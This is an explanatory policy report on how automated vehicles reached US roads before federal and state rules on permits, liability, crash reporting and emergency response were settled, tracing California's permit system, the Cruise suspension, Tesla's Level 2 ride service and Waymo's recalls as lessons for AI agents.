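# Deploying autonomous systems first and regulating them later: the record of automated cars and what it implies for AI agents

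## What was left unsettled when automated vehicles reached public roads?

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. In the mid-2010s carmakers began selling Americans cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while a human driver watches the road. Other companies built cars that need no driver and ran them as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. By March 2026 driverless services were running in cities including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

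Both forms of automated vehicle went into use before the federal government had written standards for how well they must drive. Officials knowingly left questions of permission, responsibility and payment for later. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human input on each, have since also come into wide use before rules on liability and oversight were settled.

### Who is driving

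SAE International, the engineering society whose scale US regulators use, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | The human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The human, who must supervise constantly | Lane centring plus adaptive cruise control |
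| 3 | Drives in limited conditions and may ask the human to take over | The system, until it asks | Traffic-jam driving |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and never needs the human to take over | The system | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system | None on sale |

The most important distinction in driving automation is between Level 2 and Level 3. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), SAE International's chart for the general public, classifies everything up to Level 2 as "driver support", which means the person in the seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise are driver support systems. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, and the person is not driving while it is on.

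These levels describe a role that people do not always fill. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) gives the example of someone who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. That person is still the driver but is neglecting the role. Classifying a system as Level 2 therefore establishes that the driver should be watching the road, but not that the driver is doing so.

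### How American vehicle law works

American vehicle law lets manufacturers sell first and the government step in afterwards. Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and each manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet them, which is called self-certification. NHTSA then buys some new cars from dealers and tests them, choosing the models and standards where it expects the most harm. The test procedures are for the agency's own checks, and NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run every test on it.

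According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), no specific federal barrier prevented the sale of a self-driving car that met existing standards and kept a conventional design, with a steering wheel and pedals. Very few of those standards addressed how well software drives. Bryant Walker Smith's *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014) had reached a similar conclusion from the principle that everything is permitted unless the law prohibits it.

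NHTSA's main power applies after a vehicle is sold. It can investigate the vehicle and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no standard applies. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) stated that this power covers weaknesses in automated technology. An investigation usually begins with a report of trouble from a manufacturer, an owner or the police, and generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. After a recall, the manufacturer has to notify owners and pay for the remedy, which for a software fault may be an over-the-air update.

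States handle the rest, including driver licensing, car registration, traffic law and its enforcement, and the rules on insurance and liability. This split works as long as a person is driving, but it becomes awkward when the car is also the driver. The Department of Transportation anticipated this and expected its own work to include tasks similar to "licensing" a non-human driver, but it had no power to make such a driver pass a test before going on the road.

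Unlike NHTSA, regulators in many other countries approve vehicle types before sale, and the Federal Aviation Administration approves autopilot software before airliners may use it. The Department of Transportation looked at this model in 2016 without endorsing it. To adopt it, NHTSA would have needed a new statute and far more staff, and it had no agreed measure of good automated driving to test against. Aviation officials pointed out that they deal with a handful of manufacturers and only rarely with an entirely new airliner, whereas carmakers bring out new models every year.

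### Seven problems that officials could see

In 2013, NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* called it premature to regulate the technical performance of self-driving cars and advised states to allow them for testing only. The agency intended the delay to be short. It planned a first phase of research on driver behaviour within two years and hoped to have, within four years, basic performance requirements that could become standards. The programme had no separate funding. By September 2016 the Department of Transportation was writing guidance rather than binding rules for cars close to market, because guidance was faster.

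Seven problems appear in both documents, including who could permit these cars to operate. NHTSA could not authorise a car to run with nobody at the wheel, and the Department of Transportation urged states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government. It offered states an optional model procedure for testing, in which a company would apply to a lead agency, certify that it followed the federal guidance, describe how it trained its operators and show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles, but the laws differed on permits and on whether a backup driver had to be on board.

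It was also unclear who should be ticketed for traffic violations, since a ticket has to be issued to a driver. In 2013 NHTSA noted that several state laws defined the driver as whoever switched the system on, even if that person was not in the car. In 2016 the Department of Transportation suggested that states could treat the system itself as the driver from Level 3 upwards, though it still wanted a licensed human available at Level 3. Treating the system as the driver still leaves open whom the police should fine.

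The department's 2016 list of gaps in regulation included emergency response. Developers were to plan for encounters with emergency vehicles. The department also warned that fire, police and ambulance crews could be at risk around a crashed automated car if they had not been trained for the possibility that it might run silently, be started remotely or move unexpectedly.

Human attention was perhaps the best understood of the unsettled problems. In 2013 NHTSA asked how drivers perform over long stretches of automation and how a car should hand control back to them. In 2016 the Department of Transportation wrote that people have a limited capacity to stay alert once they disengage from driving. Its advice was mild: makers of Level 3 systems should "consider" whether to monitor the driver's engagement, and makers of Level 2 systems should do what they could to limit use by inattentive drivers.

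Federal guidance on crash data was voluntary. In 2013, NHTSA encouraged states to collect reports of crashes, near crashes and failures that forced a test driver to take over. The 2016 policy recommended that companies record enough data to reconstruct any crash involving injury, death or a tow, and that they plan to share data with one another.

The department left the states to decide who should pay for harm. It asked them to consider how to divide liability among owners, operators, passengers and manufacturers, and suggested that a commission might study the matter.

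The last problem was how to prove safety before release. The department asked companies for a voluntary letter covering 15 areas, from cybersecurity to crash behaviour. For each area, the company would tick one of three boxes (meets the guidance, does not meet it, not applicable) and a named official would sign. A company that ticked "does not meet" could still go ahead with the release.

### The case for deploying first

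The policy had serious arguments behind it. They rest on three premises, which are worth considering separately because they do not all support waiting equally long.

The first premise is that regulators who write rules early don't know enough about the technology. The best-known version comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is young. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution. James Owens, then running NHTSA as its deputy administrator, made the official version of the argument around January 2021 in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*. By law a standard must meet a safety need, be practicable and come with objective, repeatable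 tests, and Owens held that no one can write such tests for a design that is still changing. He could point to airbags, which NHTSA mandated before it understood them well. Early airbags killed or badly injured many people, particularly women, who sat too close to the steering wheel.

This is a good argument for delaying performance standards, but a much weaker one for delaying the other decisions that officials postponed. A legislature can decide who receives the ticket or who compensates a pedestrian without knowing how a car's sensors will develop. NHTSA drew the same distinction in 2013, when it called technical regulation premature but recommended in the same document that states require crash reports, special licences for test drivers and written plans to protect other road users.

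The second premise is that companies can learn things on public roads that they cannot learn from tests. Driving software improves by encountering unusual situations, and small test fleets encounter them slowly. RAND, a policy research institute, calculated in 2016 that proving safety by test driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has defended a general principle of this kind, "permissionless innovation", which holds that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that anyone who wants to restrict them should have to show a serious harm. A company learns from its own fleet as a matter of course, but regulators, rival companies and the public learn only if somebody collects the results and shares them. A policy of learning by deployment therefore depends heavily on crash reporting, which was itself one of the problems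 put off.

The third premise is that delay causes deaths. In 2015, 35,092 people died on US roads, and the department tied 94 percent of crashes to human choice or error. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they ran, and over the short term in most of them.

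RAND's companion article, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares two of these futures. In one, consumers can buy cars that are 10 percent safer in 2020. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and sales begin only in 2040. Buyers adopt the cars faster, but the cars save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070. The delay loses twenty years of use and improvement, which accounts for the difference of roughly half a million lives.

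The case for early release assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers on the day of release, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to check this. They also warned that a public backlash after a bad crash could stop the industry altogether, and Kalra thought the right moment probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company; RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Events have not followed the early-release scenario. Consumers could not buy a self-driving car in 2020, and in March 2026 Level 4 was still confined to limited services in certain cities.

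The more important limit of RAND's comparison is that the harm in its second scenario comes from requiring cars to be nearly perfect before release. A duty to report crashes, or to name someone who answers for traffic violations, would delay release much less, if at all. One can accept RAND's calculation and still think that most of the seven problems should have had an answer on the first day.

### What waiting puts at risk

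Defenders of early deployment also have to answer the other half of Collingridge's argument. Adam Thierer quotes it in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), which says that by the time the need for change is clear, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming". By then, people have built businesses, habits and towns around the technology. The Collingridge dilemma is that regulators lack the knowledge to act well early on and the leverage to do so later.

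Software weakens the dilemma in one respect, because a carmaker can change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, which nobody could do with the cars of 1908. The arrangements around the car are more likely to become fixed. For instance, a software update does not change what drivers have come to expect from a feature they paid for, or which data a company is used to keeping to itself.

Experience with other technologies suggests that some risks of automated driving will be harder to control than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, found that societies have managed risks better when the cause of harm is well understood, even if the technology is new, and worse when the risk depends on how people respond to the technology. A car hitting a pedestrian is a familiar kind of harm. But drivers may also gradually stop watching the road because the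 system nearly always works, and the article's finding suggests that this risk will be among the harder ones to control because it depends on their behaviour.

The trial is also open to an objection of principle, because cyclists sharing the road never chose to take part, unlike people who buy a car with driver assistance or hail a robotaxi. Defenders can reply that cyclists never agreed to share the road with learner drivers either, and Kalra herself asked whether society should admit automated cars while they drive like teenagers. But the public accepts the risk from new drivers partly because they have to pass a driving test and can be fined or lose their licence. Officials had left the equivalent checks for automated cars until later, so the reply works only to the extent that someone has since supplied them.

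### When a deferred problem counts as resolved

A deferred problem is a problem of safety, responsibility or oversight that people knew about at launch and left for later. It counts as *resolved* if a binding rule or settled practice now covers it and there is evidence that the failure has become rarer, since a rule on paper may change nothing. "Rarer" means less frequent for a given amount of driving, known as exposure. A fleet that doubles its mileage and has the same number of crashes has halved its crash rate.

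An issue is *partly resolved* if there is a rule but no sign yet of fewer failures, if failures have fallen but nothing obliges companies to keep them down, or if a rule is binding only in some states or for some vehicles.

A problem has *hardened into default practice* if no rule ever settled it and companies, users or regulators now treat the existing way of handling it as normal. The practice may be harmless or even good, but nobody decided on it, and changing it would now disrupt people who rely on it.

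The voluntary safety letter has become default practice. In 2016 the Department of Transportation listed a rule to make it compulsory among its next steps, and in 2017 NHTSA introduced the present version, the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. The letters were still voluntary on 13 March 2026, by which time 33 companies had submitted one and 24 of the letters were public, according to the Congressional Research Service. The letters describe a company's safety measures but are not evidence that its cars crash less. NHTSA still uses them as one way of gathering information. A rule making them compulsory would move the verdict from default practice to partly resolved, where it would stay until someone could link the letters to fewer failures on the road.

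## Did permits keep robotaxis under control?

The states had to decide whether a car could run without a human driver. California built the most demanding permit system in the country, and in October 2023 it used that system to take one of its two main robotaxi fleets off the road. But companies have also avoided the system by moving to another state or by classifying their cars as human-driven.

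### Two agencies, two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines and other hired cars, decides whether they may carry passengers. CPUC describes its permit as additional to the DMV's.

The DMV issues three permits, which a company has to earn in order. The first allows testing with a trained driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The second allows testing with that seat empty. The third, for deployment, allows the company to offer its service to the public. The CPUC runs four passenger programmes, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* ties each of them to a DMV permit.

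| CPUC programme | DMV permit required | Safety driver on board | Fares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless Pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered Deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless Deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

The DMV can demand crash reports, answers about particular incidents, and proof that a company can pay $5 million in damages. It can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk of death or injury. It normally gives 15 days' notice, but it must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then demand a hearing.

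The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan for driverless service. Since a decision in November 2024, it has also required reports on individual incidents, including collisions, citations and stoppages, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. When the DMV suspends a company, the CPUC's permission lapses automatically.

Cities cannot grant or refuse permits themselves. They can comment on an application or protest against it, and the DMV requires companies to tell them in writing where and when driverless testing will take place. In 2024 the CPUC let Waymo, Google's sister company, charge for rides in Los Angeles and San Mateo County despite protests from local officials, TechSpot reported. Airports are the exception, because a robotaxi company needs an airport's written consent to serve it. San Francisco can therefore block service at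 the airport it owns, but not on its streets.

### Uber's departure in 2016

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a DMV test permit, which then cost $150. Uber argued it did not need one. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars had an employee at the wheel who monitored them constantly. In Uber's view, that made them legally equivalent to a Tesla on Autopilot.

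The DMV disagreed, and a week later it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had ordered state agencies the year before to support such testing. Ducey publicly welcomed the company.

California won the legal argument when Uber applied for the permit, which it received in March 2017. But the state had no authority over Uber's cars in Arizona, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. Governor Ducey then suspended Uber's testing. A California permit might not have prevented the death, since Uber held one at the time and a permit for testing with a driver required little evidence of how well the software drove.

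Uber's argument about test cars fails under the DMV's current rules. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulations adopted in 2026, whether a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle does not depend on whether a person is monitoring it.

### The vote of August 2023

California first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018, relying largely on the companies' own assurances. A manufacturer had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied it was safe for public roads, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

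The regulators made up for this by letting companies expand in small steps. In early 2022, Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), received the first permits to charge fares for rides with safety drivers on board. Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) lists the limits. Cruise could operate on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could drive in heavy fog or heavy rain.

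By the summer of 2023, both companies wanted to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. City officials objected, mainly because the cars kept getting in the way of fire crews. On 10 August, the CPUC approved both requests three to one. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma voted no because the companies had not yet been required to explain the interference and the commission lacked the information to judge safety, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. Commissioner John Reynolds, formerly Cruise's top lawyer, called the incidents cited by the fire department anecdotal and said that safety was the DMV's responsibility.

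Reynolds described the division of labour accurately, and it helps explain why the city's complaint failed. The CPUC was traditionally concerned with harm to passengers, and the DMV's incident reports chiefly recorded crashes. A robotaxi parked across a fire station's driveway has neither harmed its passengers nor crashed. The CPUC treated the problem as another body's responsibility, and the city had no vote in the CPUC's decision.

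The commissioners who approved the expansion relied on being able to reverse their decision. SFist's *State Commission Votes to Approve Autonomous Taxi Expansion in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Commissioner Darcie Houck warned the companies they could still lose their permits if they did not address the city's concerns quickly. Eight days after the vote, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

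### What Cruise told its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and, according to the DMV's suspension order, showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video at the meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had played or tried to play the full video to several agencies, at times over a poor internet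 connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The CPUC did not receive the full video until 19 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately, citing the risk to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. The CPUC's permissions also lapsed, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists three Cruise permits as suspended. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere, including Texas and Arizona, where no state regulator had ordered it to.

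The financial penalties came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC in a settlement approved in June 2024. That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. GM had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

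The suspension took Cruise's cars off the road the same day and left the company with no service to sell in its main market, which fines of that size could not have done. It applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept operating, so it was not the industry-wide halt that Kalra and Groves had feared. It is less clear how much the suspension contributed to GM's exit fourteen months later, because GM also had the commercial reasons it gave.

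But how well revocation works depends on what the regulator knows. Twenty-two days passed between the crash and the suspension, and for the first eleven the DMV did not have the full video. The company had the most important evidence, and the DMV learned that it was missing something only because another agency mentioned it.

California has been less clear about how a suspended company gets back on the road. A 2018 CPUC decision requires the commission to determine that a pilot service can safely resume, while a 2020 decision requires only that a deployment permit stay suspended until the DMV reinstates its own permit. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published that September for the commissioners to vote on, would let staff restore permission once a company showed that it had fixed the problem. San Francisco's transport agency wanted staff to have that power only for pilots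 with a safety driver, and never where the suspension involved safety or misleading the commission. Under the city's version, a company in Cruise's position would have to persuade the commissioners in public.

### What a company must show since April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that rely much less on companies' word than the old ones did. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Together, the two phases require at least 100,000 miles for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones before commercial driverless service can begin.

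The 50,000-mile requirement is modest for cars. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), and even that is far less than RAND thought might be needed to prove safety by driving alone. Driving 50,000 miles can expose a system that drives badly, but it can't establish that a system that seems to drive well is safer than a person.

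Companies therefore meet most of their burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. It has to cover 14 subjects, including testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and what the company does after a crash. DMV staff review it and may consult outside experts. The law firm Covington contrasts this with the voluntary safety letters that companies send to NHTSA, a federal agency that neither approves nor comments on them.

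The requirement still leaves a lot to judgement. Companies submit a description of their evidence, not the full evidence, which the California DMV thought would be too technical and voluminous. The DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that there is no single safety standard for automated driving, so each company explains which standards it chose and how it applied them. Covington points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk". How strict the system is will depend on how confidently DMV staff question a company's engineers.

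The DMV also gained penalties short of suspension. It can order a company to run fewer cars, stay out of certain areas, operate for fewer hours or put a driver back in the seat, immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The restriction stays until the company submits data showing that it has dealt with the cause. In August 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet; it could now order this. A regulator that can only impose a full suspension may hesitate to do so over a run of minor failures, so the smaller penalties may matter more in practice. The same rules created notices of noncompliance for traffic violations and new duties towards emergency crews.

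Companies also need permission to expand. To test driverless cars in a new area, on a new type of road or at different hours, a company must apply again, after at least 25,000 miles of testing with a driver. The CPUC reviews expansions of commercial service separately. Waymo asked to expand its territory in January 2026, and CPUC staff approved the request with effect from 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The approval added Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Engadget, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). In 2023, an expansion within a single city had required a contested vote by the commissioners.

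### Driverless trucks

Until April 2026, California banned driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Companies can now apply to test and deploy them for freight. Companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in the first testing phase in other states if they submit the reports that California would have required. The trucks may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless the roads are on a direct route between depots, terminals and similar sites. They may not carry oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers or a household's furniture.

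The DMV had proposed that companies list every route their trucks would use. It dropped the idea after companies objected that the list would be burdensome to maintain as they grew. Teamsters California, the union that represents many truck drivers, thinks the rules concede too much. It sued the DMV over them in August 2026, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026).

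The long ban did more to send the technology elsewhere than to hold it back. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, when Texas required no permit. The provision for out-of-state miles reflects this history, since the companies most ready to apply in California will have gained most of their experience on other states' roads.

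### Easier states

Arizona requires much less than California. Ducey signed an order in 2018, which the legislature later turned into law, that lets a company run cars with nobody inside. The company must first declare in writing that the cars meet federal standards, obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. To sell rides, it also needs the ordinary ride-hailing permit. Arizona requires no minimum mileage or safety case. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, almost two years before any company could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

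Texas went further in 2017 by allowing driverless cars without any state permit, provided they had insurance and a data recorder and could obey traffic law, and by barring cities from adding their own rules. Under a law passed in 2025, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles since 2026 to carry passengers or freight commercially without a driver. The application relies on the company's own statements about its vehicles, much as in Arizona, but the state can now suspend, restrict or cancel the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

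Nevada uses permits to limit the number of robotaxis. In August 2026 it approved driverless passenger services by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists first-year caps of 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. The caps are generous, but the state must review them before the fleets can grow further.

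Companies have avoided California's permits by moving to other states, most clearly Uber in 2016 and later the truck developers. This has mattered less for robotaxis, because a taxi service has to operate where its customers are. Waymo accepted every stage of the California process and waited more than six months for its latest expansion there. The gap between states has also narrowed, because Texas now requires companies to have permission, which it can withdraw.

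### Tesla's drivers

The second way to avoid the permit rules is still available. In July 2025, Tesla began selling "Robotaxi" rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in cars whose human drivers use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. That software is a Level 2 system, so the human is legally the driver.

Tesla's permits follow from this classification. Its charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind a limousine firm holds, allows a human to drive passengers in a traditional vehicle. The CPUC confirmed that Tesla had no authorisation for autonomous vehicles, in a statement printed in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. Tesla's only DMV permit was the entry-level one for testing with a human in the driver's seat, according to Aaj News' *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits*. San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout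 in Bay Area Has Human Driver* reported that, according to the DMV, this permit does not cover commercial passenger service.

As a result, Tesla does not have to give the CPUC the data on collisions, citations and stoppages that Waymo must provide. Electrek (2026) reported in March that a CPUC official had confirmed that Tesla's operations "are not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements". The DMV's reporting requirements cover cars that Tesla tests as autonomous vehicles, but not its Level 2 ride service. Federal crash reporting still covers Level 2 systems, but on different terms.

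In a filing with the CPUC, Tesla (2026) agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programmes, because California's vehicle code does not class them as autonomous. Tesla said it would accept reasonable rules for these cars in a separate proceeding. In the same filing, it described its service in Austin, Texas, as autonomous.

The legal point is sound but incomplete. A chauffeur who uses driver assistance is still a chauffeur, and it would be odd to require a robotaxi permit for every taxi driver with lane centring. But Tesla's drivers supervise the same software for a whole shift, and the CPUC is not collecting the data that would show how well they watch the road.

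Both agencies can close the gap. The DMV's 2026 definition of an autonomous vehicle covers systems "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, and the DMV may consider a manufacturer's demonstrations and media reports when deciding which systems qualify. The CPUC included driver assistance in the scope of the rulemaking it opened in August 2025 (CPUC, 2025).

The question of who may put a driverless car into service is partly settled. California, Texas and Nevada have binding permits that they can withdraw, and the Cruise suspension showed that withdrawal works. But the conditions vary widely by state, and California's strictest ones are too new to have a track record. Paid rides in supervised Level 2 cars are becoming default practice. Tesla was already running the service when the CPUC took up the question, so any rule it writes now will have to fit a business that already has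 customers.

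## Have driverless cars stopped breaking traffic law and blocking emergency crews?

A permit determines whether a driverless car may be on the road. It does much less to prevent failures such as making illegal turns, parking in front of fire engines or driving past school buses while children are getting off. By December 2026 California had written rules for some of these failures, but there was little evidence that any had become rarer.

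### Traffic tickets

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car, found nobody inside and let it go because state law gave them no way to cite a company for a moving violation. Police could already issue parking tickets to driverless cars, since those go to the vehicle's registered owner.

The obstacle was a choice in state law. Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law since 2017. Austin's school district has issued many $300 tickets for Waymos that passed its buses, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

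California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to address the problem, and the law took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible, which has 72 hours to respond. The notice carries no ordinary fine, but it gives the DMV grounds to look into how the company's cars drive. The DMV can then limit the company's permit with the powers it gained in April.

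A notice can be weaker or stronger than a ticket, depending on what the DMV does with it. A fine of a few hundred dollars hardly matters to a company of Waymo's size, whereas a limit on its permit costs it business. But a human driver who collects enough points in a year loses their licence more or less automatically, while the DMV decides whether to act against a company that collects notices. To decide, the DMV will also need mileage figures, since larger fleets will collect more notices.

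Austin's experience suggests that tickets alone would not have helped much, since Waymo kept receiving them there for weeks while the same fault continued. The tickets were useful mainly as dated evidence for the company and federal investigators, and California's notices may be useful for the same reason. California has partly resolved the problem of traffic violations. It has a binding rule, but there is no sign yet that cars break the law less often per mile.

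### Emergency scenes

San Francisco's fire department began complaining about robotaxis in 2022. That April, a Cruise car blocked a fire engine on its way to an early-morning fire. In June, another drove over a hose that firefighters were using. In January 2023, a Cruise car approached the hoses at a fire and stopped only when firefighters broke its front window. By August 2023, the department had logged more than 50 incidents that year, a record that one of the state's commissioners dismissed as anecdotal.

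California's 2026 rules address many of those complaints. Companies must staff a line for emergency crews and answer within 30 seconds, and each car must let a firefighter standing next to it talk to a person through it. Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message, an electronic instruction that marks off an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

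These duties are more useful once a crew knows it has a problem and someone is free to report it. In the first minutes of a fire, before anyone has drawn a boundary, the car itself has to recognise a hose, a flare or an officer waving it back.

NHTSA (2026) took up that second problem in a letter to developers on 8 July, a week after the Californian duties began. It reported "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, smoke and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called the failure a "functional insufficiency", a safety-engineering term meaning that the system is working as designed but the design is not good enough. He refused to class emergency scenes as "edge cases", the industry's term for situations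 too unusual to plan for.

The letter was blunt but imposed very little. Morrison told companies to make the problem a priority and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He set no deadline for a fix and no measure of success, and the only threat was NHTSA's existing enforcement power. NHTSA added in the accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had started work on performance standards and new safety guidance.

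The failures continued after the July meetings were due. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo traced the recall to a collision that happened after one of its cars had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). A human driver would probably assume that the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November.

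Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, in July. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes its main parts: standard emergency protocols for every company, a 24-hour hotline and nationwide digital geofencing. Waymo supports the bill. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, welcomed it but said that much of it was already in place in the city.

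His remark also shows the bill's limits. The bill would extend to other states roughly what San Francisco had when NHTSA wrote its letter. It mostly addresses communication between crews and companies, so it would do less about a car that does not recognise the scene in front of it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, Mullin will have to reintroduce it.

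The problem of driverless cars interfering at emergency scenes is therefore partly resolved in California and unresolved in most of the country. California's requirements had been in force for five months by December, too short a time to judge them.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers behind a school bus must stop when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and on an undivided road oncoming drivers must stop too. In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car, which had no safety operator on board, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, then continued down the other side past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October.

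Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

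Waymo reacted quickly. The first known incident happened on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles came on 10 December, after the updates were finished. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

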